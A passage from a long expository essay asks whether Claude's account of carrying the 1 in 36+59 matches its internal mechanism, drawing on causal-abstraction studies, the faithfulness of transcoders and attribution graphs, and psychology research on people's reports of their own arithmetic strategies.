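and any λ between these two values will do. On the left, 2δ is the smallest gap between the groups along d. The push may have to move activity from as far as m on one side of the steering direction to beyond a threshold t on the other. On the right, v is the largest difference within a group along d, and g is the shortest distance from normal activity to a threshold. So the groups must be compact and well separated, but d and s don't need to have anything to do with each other. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

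### The carry in Llama

Sutter and colleagues then looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. In one example, the base was 27+64=91 and the source was 18+11=29, which has no carry, so a successful swap should change 91 to 81. Mueller and colleagues had already tried this with rotations, with little success. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map that could also stretch two of the coordinates after the rotation. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others.

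This small change made the swaps much more successful, most of all in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then checked whether the model used what the map had found, and the evidence suggests that it did not. Without that check, a researcher could have concluded from the swaps that Llama carries.

Removing the two dimensions from Llama's activity lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If Llama had depended on the first pair for its carries, it should have got many more sums wrong. Language models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this check isn't conclusive by itself.

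The researchers also moved sums to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Ordinary sums with a carry lay in a different place from those without one, but both places were in a region where the answer stayed the same. The swap changed only one of the two coordinates, which moved the activity into another region, where the answer changed by 10. The researchers ran the same test on the feature for singular and plural subjects, which Pythia 1B does use, and found that ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

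Sutter and colleagues also trained maps in which the carry was supposed to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. The swaps therefore supported even a carry that changes the answer by 3, which no sensible method of addition has. Apparently a map can connect the difference between sums with and without a carry to almost any change in the answer.

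Parasite features don't seem to be limited to arithmetic. In the same Llama model, the researchers made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model judged it positive or negative, although that should have depended on the adjectives. On average, a swap made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other. In Pythia 1B and Qwen2 1.5B, they could make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and more flexible maps did this better than rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps. This might mean that rotations can find parasite features there too, but the researchers leave the question open.

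This doesn't rule out a carry in Llama. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model could still represent one non-linearly. But a future study that reported a carry variable in Claude based on a high IIA would establish very little. Such swaps only require that researchers can tell from the model's activity whether a sum has a carry, and can push the answer up or down by 10. The first can be true even if the model doesn't carry, and the second is hardly surprising in a model that gives numerical answers.

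To be convincing, the study would also have to show that removing the variable causes errors on sums that need a carry, and that a map trained the same way can't make the carry change the answer by 3. Low scores are more informative. If a search with simple maps fails, as it largely did in Gemma, Llama and Olmo, that is some evidence against a carry, and adding flexibility until the search succeeds doesn't cancel it.

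The evidence for carrying in small networks is much less exposed to this problem, because it doesn't depend on learned directions. Quirke and colleagues swapped carries using the networks' own attention heads, and Kruthoff disabled whole parts of the networks.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues described *interpretability illusions*, which combine a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with a "dormant" direction that could affect the output but is normally inactive. Swapping activity along a direction that mixes the two activates the dormant one. They concluded that such a swap misrepresents how the network works, because it relies on activity that has no effect on the output.

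Wu and colleagues replied that relying on ignored activity isn't necessarily a fault. A genuine feature can point partly in a direction that later layers respond to and partly in one they ignore, so moving the whole feature also moves the ignored part. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation found with DAS can still serve its purpose if it lets us predict and control what the network does.

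The reply about angles shows that Makelov and colleagues' criterion is too strict, but it doesn't save the claim that Llama computes a carry. Sutter and colleagues object that the model doesn't use a parasite feature's discriminative direction to control its steering direction. This can be true even if the model uses the discriminative direction in some other task and the steering direction is active in normal use. Their objection therefore doesn't depend on the swap using activity that the model ignores.

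The reply about prediction and control is harder to apply. An experimenter can use the map for the carry to lower Llama's answers by 10, and that may be enough for some purposes. But the experimenter can use another map to lower them by 3 in the same circumstances. If control were all that mattered, both maps would be equally good explanations of how Llama adds. "I carried the 1" is a claim about what happened when nobody interfered, and being able to control the answer doesn't show whether it is true.

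### Which maps should count?

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the theorem that any algorithm fits any network, and to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map connects them. But they think most of these claims, though true, explain very little.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that computes whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. It computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No part of the circuit represents whether the second pair matches. But one can deduce this from the other two values, and a suitable map treats the deduction as a variable that an experimenter can set, much like calculating a "carry" from the total. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair first, but they understand why someone would refuse to explain its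 behaviour that way.

They argue that an explanation is good if it helps us predict what a system will do in new situations or after more training. A child who has really learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces should be able to compare arrows too, if the child can tell up from down. A map that picks out variables "native to how the system works" is likely to support such predictions, while a contrived one probably won't. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would do on new versions of a task.

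This gives a reasonable test for Claude, which uses the same "6 plus 9" lookup in ordinary sums and in the journal citation where it predicts the year 1995. Suppose someone found a carry variable using only sums written like "36+59=". If Claude carries, setting the same variable to 0 in the citation should change the predicted year from 1995 to 1985. If the mapping only fitted the original sums, we would have no particular reason to expect that change.

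The test has to be this demanding because false explanations can pass milder versions. The map that seemed to find a carry in Llama worked on pairs of sums not used in training, and so did the maps that changed the answer by other amounts. The flexible maps in the 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues also fitted new examples, even for methods the networks had not been trained to use. Testing on new names exposed the false alignment in the random language model, but only because the researchers had kept those names out of the training data.

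Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the more contrived maps are "strikingly difficult" to find in practice. This was true of one algorithm for comparing pairs, whose IIA stayed at around 50%. But in most of Sutter and colleagues' experiments the flexible maps were close to perfect, so difficulty alone does little to rule out contrived maps.

We also can't just ban complicated maps. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences, and found that the networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of the activity, so linear maps can't separate them. A language model might store a carry in some equally awkward form. Simple maps can miss variables that a network uses, but if we allow maps of any complexity, we can find anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and know of no principled way to choose the limit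 on complexity. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limit to differ between kinds of system and task.

So whether Claude carries may depend on which map we choose. The question can still have a factual answer once we have chosen the map for reasons that don't depend on whether it makes the carrying account true. Suppose both sides agree, from other evidence, on everything in Claude that represents the sum of the ones digits. If we then change that represented sum while Claude adds 36 and 59, its answer can't match both the carry model's and the parallel model's. People could still disagree about what represents the ones sum, but that is a question about Claude that further experiments can address.

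A defender of the carrying account could always reject the result and look for another map that fits. With the same freedom, someone could also find a map for the residue method, or for any other correct way of adding that the network has room for. Claude would then have been just as justified in saying "I added the remainders."

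## How much of the mismatch could come from the replacement model?

The attribution graph for 36+59 is a diagram of a replacement model that researchers trained to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the replacement model adds differently from Claude, the graph could contradict a true account. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, even on short prompts, and that some mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of its tools.

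A replacement model can include steps that the original doesn't perform, or leave out steps that it does. Omissions matter more for judging Claude's account of carrying, because the account may be right if the graph leaves out a carry that Claude performs. If the graph instead contains a lookup feature that Claude lacks, the parallel-pathway description is less accurate, but Claude still doesn't carry.

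### Building the replacement model

A *transcoder* is a network trained to imitate an MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in small language models. Each transcoder replaces one MLP, a design now called a *per-layer transcoder*.

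For Claude, Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and a(ℓ) the activities of the features there. An *encoder*, which is a table of weights E(ℓ), determines how strongly each feature responds:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU keeps a value if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0. *Decoders* then turn the active features into a prediction ŷ(ℓ) of the MLP's output y(ℓ):

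ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here D(1→ℓ) specifies what the features at layer 1 write to layer ℓ, and so on. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term.

Training minimises the sum of two penalties. One is the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ), added up over all layers. The other is a charge for each active feature:

λ × tanh(c × w × a)

In this formula, a is the feature's activity, w is the length of the vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one. Training therefore favours accurate predictions that use few features. Neither penalty depends on whether the transcoder reaches its predictions by the same steps as the original model.

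The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, which is roughly the share of the variation in the MLPs' output that it failed to reproduce. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and its error was about 11.5%.

### An exact match on one prompt

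If we replace every MLP with the transcoder's predictions, we get a complete replacement model that can process text by itself. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. This was a fairly hard test because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Such percentages depend heavily on the prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts written for its own experiments, so the higher figure doesn't show that its transcoders were twice as good.

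Errors in one layer also change the input to the next, so they can build up. Attribution graphs therefore describe a *local replacement model*, which researchers adjust to fit a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record which tokens its attention heads attend to and how it rescales its activity between layers. They then hold both fixed ("freeze" them) in the replacement. Finally, they add whatever the transcoder did not reproduce at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but have no inputs.

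With its corrections, the local replacement model has exactly the same activity and output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same procedure, so researchers still use it.

The exact match is no evidence that the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original. Even a transcoder with no features would match perfectly after this correction, because the error nodes would supply the whole output of every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a simple approximation of a curve around one point, which can agree with the curve there and diverge further away. Comparing the mechanisms requires making the same change inside both models and checking whether they respond in the same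 way. The replacement's *mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which they do.

### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

To test whether a graph could predict effects in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues first disabled every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the features further along changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order of size and 0 that its order was no better than chance. This figure is an average over prompts, so we can't infer from it how accurate the graph for 36+59 is.

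In their second check, they disturbed the activity in the original model and the local replacement by the same amount and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. But the differences grew over later layers. In the 18-layer model, the direction of the changes gradually became less accurate, and their size could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the rescaling between layers causes much of the error in size.

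These results support claims about short stretches of a graph better than claims about long ones. For example, the claim that "6 plus 9" leads to "ends in 5" covers one step, so it is safer than a claim about everything that follows from the 6.

### Features that the network doesn't have

Even one layer at a time, a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. For each number x, it computes

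max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on random lists correctly learned these two parts for each number. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer for it, and the features for the first three numbers stopped activating on it.

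The original network processes that list like any other, so the new feature is an artefact. It appears because training penalises one active feature less than three. Olah found that whether it appears depends on how often the list is repeated and how strongly training penalises active features.

Two-digit sums and familiar calculations recur in ordinary text, so a transcoder might memorise some of them. It could then have features for particular sums that Claude itself computes with a more general method. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the "6 plus 9" lookup, because that lookup is active for many pairs of numbers and in quite different kinds of text.

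Olah argues that having to match the original model after every layer limits how far per-layer transcoders can diverge from it. Two sorting programs that had the same contents in memory after every step would probably use the same method. In a preliminary experiment on a tiny network, Olah also largely removed the artefact by training the transcoder to match the MLP's *Jacobian*, which describes how each part of the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in language models.

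Current transcoders are far from matching the Jacobian. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a match of about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be perfect. Nearly all of that score came from features that closely resembled a single neuron in the original model. The remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own.

These remaining features also varied more between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 9,800 of its 32,000 features had a close match in the other run, and most of the matched features resembled neurons. With a million features, the number with a close match rose only to about 22,000. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but it is weak evidence that the network performs a particular step.

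*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a network whose internal units are known by construction. Transcoders recovered those units considerably better than sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity instead of imitating its computation. So transcoders can find real parts of a network, though this comparison doesn't show that they find all of them.

### Steps that the transcoder skips

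Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, because a feature near the start of the model can write directly to layers near the end. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows what can go wrong in a network built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the network's first layer check whether each pair differs. One neuron in the second layer combines their results and is active only if both pairs differ.

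Both kinds of transcoder, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the network's activity perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder had eight active features, all in the first layer, and they worked as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four responded when both values in a pair were the same and cancelled the corresponding results.

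Although this transcoder had zero reconstruction error, a graph based on it would wrongly show the inputs leading straight to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate results, and disabling the neuron that combines them makes the answer impossible to compute.

Training encourages this because the penalty is smaller when one early feature writes to many layers than when each step uses a new feature. A feature that writes to one layer with strength 1 has a w of 1. If it writes to four layers with the same strength, its w is √(1+1+1+1), or 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, have a combined w of 4. The levelling off of tanh further reduces the penalty for using a single feature.

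The researchers looked for signs of the same problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, trained in an otherwise similar way, had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the top answer in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

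The two kinds of graph could also suggest different explanations for the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B can recite a common software licence, including the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested that it had simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that Gemma can't have memorised.

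This is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that Gemma uses a general feature that the cross-layer transcoder missed. Nobody knows the full mechanism in Gemma, and the per-layer transcoder could have added steps of its own. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. However, a real feature could also be spread over several neurons.

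Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible hidden step. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model should answer "Denmark". In a graph from per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so it no longer showed this interaction.

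Researchers still use cross-layer transcoders because they produce shorter graphs and usually leave less of the output to error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that cross-layer transcoders generally had higher *replacement scores* than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. The replacement score is the share of a graph's influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. But a graph that skips a step also has fewer places for errors to enter, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful graph.

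One proposed remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the bias toward early features. In an early trial on Qwen 3 models, this barely changed the distribution of active features across layers. Other proposals include letting features write only to the next few layers and rewarding features that track the activity of real neurons.

### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

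In an online discussion of the toy network, one reader suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than the two values used in training. The reader thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Another reader noted that one layer is enough to compute this function, and asked whether it mattered that the transcoder had found a one-layer solution.

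One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two programs might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. On this view, a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

The reader's standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know when a model will fail. It is too weak for judging Claude's account, because the carry algorithm and the parallel-pathway mechanism can give different answers only when an experimenter changes something inside the network. Much of the disagreement disappears if we require correct predictions about such changes as well as about new inputs. The toy transcoder fails this test because it has no second step, so it can't predict what happens when someone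 interrupts the connection between the two steps.

### Could the graph be missing a carry?

Suppose Claude did carry the 1 when adding 36+59. An early MLP would compute whether 6+9 reaches 10, and a later MLP would add the resulting 1 to the tens. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the outputs of both without a separate feature for the carry. One early feature could be active whenever the two numbers sum to at least 90, and another whenever they sum to at least 100. Together they would identify sums in the nineties directly from the two numbers, and they could write this result to the later MLP's output. The graph would then show a size pathway with no carry, much like the published graph.

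The transcoder would still have to reproduce the early MLP's carry signal, because training penalises errors in every layer. But several other features could write the signal as part of their output, as happened with the intermediate results in the toy network. For example, the "6 plus 9" lookup might write a carry as well as the last digit 5.

The published interventions make that arrangement unlikely. Suppressing a feature reverses everything it writes, so suppressing the "6 plus 9" lookup should also have removed the carry and pushed the answer towards 85. Instead, the answers spanned a range of only about 5. A carry hidden in the features of the size pathway is harder to rule out, because suppressing those features disrupts the tens digit whether or not Claude carries.

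A single carry feature would probably have been noticeable on the plots of all 10,000 sums. It would be active wherever the two ones digits add up to at least 10, which makes a triangle repeated in every ten-by-ten block. Ameisen and colleagues describe bands and grids instead. But a transcoder might divide the carry among many narrower features, perhaps one for each of the 45 pairs of digits that produce it. Such *feature splitting* is common. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve.

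The carry could also be in the activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It is a single yes-or-no signal, so it may take up little of the network's activity, and a reconstruction error of 21.7% could easily include it. In the graph, it would be part of an error node that pushed the answer towards the nineties for no visible reason. The 21.7% is not the probability that the graph is wrong, because the missing activity could be irrelevant to addition or could include a step that changes the whole explanation.

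Error nodes sometimes hide the important part of a computation. When someone asked Claude in scrambled spelling to write malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to its refusal. The addition graph is much clearer. Its pathways account for both the size and the last digit of the sum, so a carry isn't obviously needed to explain the answer.

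Freezing attention also leaves a gap in the graph, which shows what information attention moves between tokens but not why a head attended to one token instead of another. In a sentence that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before.

A network could use attention in a similar way to handle carries. In Kruthoff's small networks, attention passes information about carries from one column to the next. If a carry determined where a head attended, neither an attribution graph nor the interventions on Claude would detect it, because the researchers held attention fixed in both. This seems less likely in Claude than in Kruthoff's networks, since Claude receives each two-digit number as a single token and has no separate columns to attend between, but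 the published experiments don't test it. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, researchers have since proposed graphs that also account for attention.

Researchers then *prune* the graph by removing the nodes and connections with the least influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. A weak carry signal could be lost this way. For addition, though, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between all the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, so they weren't relying only on one pruned graph.

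Each box in the published diagram is a set of features that the researchers grouped by hand. They sometimes leave out features they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a maths problem". Someone looking for two pathways might group the features differently from someone looking for a carry. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk with a program that groups components by what activates them and how they affect the answer, then uses language models to describe each group. The paper applies this method to addition in Llama 3.1 8B, among other tasks.

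A graph covers a single prompt, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model computes 57+39 but not, by itself, how the model adds in general. This limitation matters less here than elsewhere because Claude's account was also about a single sum, and a faithful record of that run would be enough to check it.

A more direct test would be to train a cross-layer transcoder on one of the small networks known to carry. If the small network's graph showed the carry, its absence from Claude's graph would be better evidence that Claude doesn't carry. If the small network's graph showed a rough size and a last digit instead, Claude's published graph would be very weak evidence about whether Claude carries.

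### Lookup tables and periodic features

Some of the lookup features' form may come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a network can't get from two numbers to an exact sum in one step, and their argument applies to the transcoder's features as well as to Claude's own neurons. If they are right, Claude needs some intermediate step, but that step needn't consist of narrow entries such as "6 plus 9".

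In some other models, even the need for an intermediate step could come from the transcoder. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied have *gated* neurons, which roughly multiply two sums together instead of applying a threshold to a single sum. Such a neuron could multiply (a+b−4.5) by (5.5−a−b). For whole numbers a and b, the result is positive only when a+b is 5. A gated neuron can therefore detect an exact sum in one step, while a standard transcoder that imitated it would need several features.

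The penalty on active features also favours narrow ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training preserves information but not its arrangement. In their example of addition, attribution graphs contain lookup features for different combinations of numbers instead of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

Goodfire's replication found something similar in a well-understood task, in which GPT-2 must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones across many starting years. Some of the useful features in a cross-layer transcoder worked only for a narrow range of starting years, and one worked only when the starting year ended in 11. Goodfire noted that these features looked more like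 special cases in a lookup table. Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt, which may have exaggerated the difference.

Claude may not have a separate component for "6 plus 9". It might represent last digits on a circle, and the transcoder would then break that representation into separate entries. This would change the description of the last-digit pathway, but the description still wouldn't include a carry, since the Clock algorithm doesn't carry either.

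Ameisen and colleagues suggest that some less important periodic features, which repeat roughly every few numbers and are hard to interpret, might also be artefacts. The transcoder may have produced them because Claude's representation of numbers is itself periodic. Similarly, Shabalin and Piotrowski found one group of features with strong effects and another with weaker effects in three transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The stronger group matched the addition neurons identified by Feucht and colleagues, and removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The weaker group matched the neurons less closely, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider it an artefact of training, so the artefacts here were added to a real mechanism and did not replace it.

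### Evidence from the original model

Researchers can test a graph on the original model even if it describes only the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to the organisms that biologists study in place of others. Findings about it apply first to the substitute. But the paper also notes that when researchers change a feature, they observe the effect on the original model's output.

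In the addition experiments, Ameisen and colleagues changed what a group of features contributed to Claude's MLPs over a range of layers, then let Claude's later layers compute the answer. The answers 98, 91 and 1998 therefore came from Claude, not from the transcoder. If the features had been unrelated to how Claude adds, changing them should not have altered the last digit while leaving the rest of the number almost unchanged.

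Some of the other effects are less informative than they look. With attention frozen, a direct connection between two features follows from fixed weights, so an intervention is almost guaranteed to confirm it. If the graph has a direct connection from "ends in 6" to the "6 plus 9" lookup, suppressing the first will weaken the second almost automatically. The effects further along, such as those on "the sum ends in 5" and on the answer, are a better test. The size pathway stayed mostly intact, but this is also partly automatic, since the graph has no strong direct connection to it from the last-digit features. Claude's later layers could still have passed on an indirect effect, though they mostly didn't.

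The interventions were also coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where this had the greatest effect. One reason to work with groups is that disabling a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), because other features did much the same job. But results from strong changes to whole groups can't confirm every connection in the graph.

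The whole picture is less likely to be an artefact of transcoders because studies that didn't use them found similar patterns. The studies of neurons and helices in open models also found that the models work out rough sizes and exact last digits without a separate carry step. Some of the important features in Claude's graph respond to pairs of numbers in much the same way as the neurons in those studies.

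This agreement is stronger evidence for the two pathways than for the absence of a carry. A model could estimate the size of a sum and look up its last digit while also using a carry that all these methods missed. The studies also used open models, not Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they make the graph for 36+59 more plausible but don't check it directly.

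## How do studies of people and of models decide whether such a report is true?

To judge whether Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is true, we need something to compare it with. The attribution graph is one possible standard, though an imperfect one. Psychologists who study mental arithmetic have the same problem, because adults readily explain how they worked out a sum, but nobody can read the method directly from a brain. Their arguments about what to check these explanations against also apply to the newer tests of language models.

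### People who say they remembered

*When is working memory important for arithmetic?* describes three ways an adult can work out 5+7: remembering that the answer is 12 (*retrieval*), splitting the problem into 5+5=10 and 10+2=12 (*decomposition*), and counting on seven from 5 (*counting*). When researchers ask people which one they used, the most common answer is retrieval. In *Give or Take*, participants reported retrieval for 63% of additions and counting for 24%. In an earlier study by LeFevre and colleagues, the figure for retrieval was 71% with one-digit numbers.

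These percentages depend partly on how the researchers ask. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, found that adults reported more retrieval or more of the other strategies depending on which the instructions favoured. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* warns that such biases make it hard to compare percentages between studies.

When people change their report of how they did a task, the report may still be accurate, because they may have switched methods. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture, describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7+4=12 were correct. When they had to do a second task at the same time or keep repeating something aloud, fewer of them reported counting and more reported retrieval. The lecture concludes that many had really changed their method. This is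 plausible, since it is hard to count silently while saying something else.

People's reports of their strategies contain some information, since in the study of strategy ratings they predicted performance better than any other measure did. But a person could be wrong about the method they used and still give ratings that predict performance, if they say they counted when a sum felt harder.

### Remembering, or counting very fast?

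Response times provide a check that doesn't depend on what people say. Someone who adds by counting up from the larger number should take longer for each unit of the smaller one. Groen and Parkman (1972) found that young children took about 400 milliseconds longer per unit, which fits counting. Adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, far less than it takes to count one number silently.

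Groen and Parkman suggested that adults remember the answer about 95% of the time and count like children the other 5%. The average increase would then be 5% of 400 milliseconds, or 20 milliseconds. On this view, adults who say they remembered are usually right.

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) timed 91 adults on sums of two numbers from 1 to 4, which nearly everyone had assumed adults know by heart. Response times rose steadily with the size of both numbers. Barrouillet and Thevenot argued that adults may instead move along a mental sequence of numbers, using a counting procedure so practised that they don't notice it.

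Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) asked 90 adults to solve all 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9 and say how they had done it. Even for the sums people said they had remembered, response times rose in a straight line as the numbers got larger, when both numbers were 4 or less. The researchers concluded that people mistake very fast counting for memory.

Chen and Campbell (2018) reanalyzed the same data and disagreed. Some of the very small sums didn't take as long as the counting theory predicts, and they found no real boundary at 4. An existing theory of memory, in which similar sums interfere with each other, predicted the response times very well without assuming any counting.

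So "I just remembered" is false according to one theory and true according to the other, although both sides accept the same measurements. Response times don't directly show which method a person used. To check the report against them, a researcher has to know what makes one sum slower than another, and the two theories disagree about that.

The person may also be right about something narrower. Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which compares machine reports with human ones, cites the psychologists Ericsson and Simon's distinction between reporting what you attended to during a task and explaining how you did it, which takes further inference. A person who answers 3+2 and notices only the 5 can truthfully report that no counting came to mind. If they say "I remembered it", they are explaining how they got the answer, and could be wrong even if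 they noticed everything there was to notice.

### Arranging the truth in advance

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by assigning the method. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, experimenters told participants to use retrieval, decomposition or counting for 20 sums at a time, and timed them. The assigned method is then taken to be the one the person used. But a person told to solve 3+2 by counting may still think of 5 first, and the instruction doesn't show which method that person would use if left alone.

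Agreement between judges doesn't establish that a report is true. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two trained judges sorted children's descriptions into categories, including one for children who said they had subtracted the ones and then the tens. The judges agreed on 97% of the problems, so they understood the children in the same way, but the children could still have been wrong about what they did.

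The clearest cases come from experiments outside arithmetic, where researchers have a record of what happened. Šekrst and Geld describe one by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photos and then secretly handed them the other photo. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A listener could not easily have told these reasons from the ones other people gave for real choices.

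Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, used a fixed fact in a similar way to test four leading models from 2025. Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and rate its own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could also use a tool described as resetting their internal state, although it had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect.

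The task was equally impossible before and after, so the ratings were a poor guide to how well the task was going. They weren't necessarily false, because, as Szeider acknowledges, reading about the reset could have changed some internal state that the ratings then tracked accurately. Kirk and Ashcraft's result allows the same two readings, since a change in what someone reports may be an error or may reflect a change in the thing reported.

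### Training a model to match an answer key

Researchers can intervene on a language model's internals and check the model's answers against the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also trained models on such results. They kept the original model unchanged as the *target* and trained a copy of it, the *explainer*, to answer three kinds of question about the target.

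The first question was which inputs activate a particular direction in the target's residual stream. The researchers put the direction itself into the explainer's input, in place of a word, and the explainer had to describe it in English. They compared its descriptions with labels that other software had written for features of Llama 3.1 8B.

The second concerned the effects of interventions. For example, the researchers gave the target "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from "France" and, if so, to what. The explainer had to predict the result.

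For the third, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and ran the target with and without it. The explainer had to predict how removing the hint would change the target's answer.

| Question | Answer key | Trained copy of the target | Another trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this direction? | Automatic label | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What if this activity is replaced? | Result of the replacement | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
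| What if the hint is removed? | Result of removing it | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

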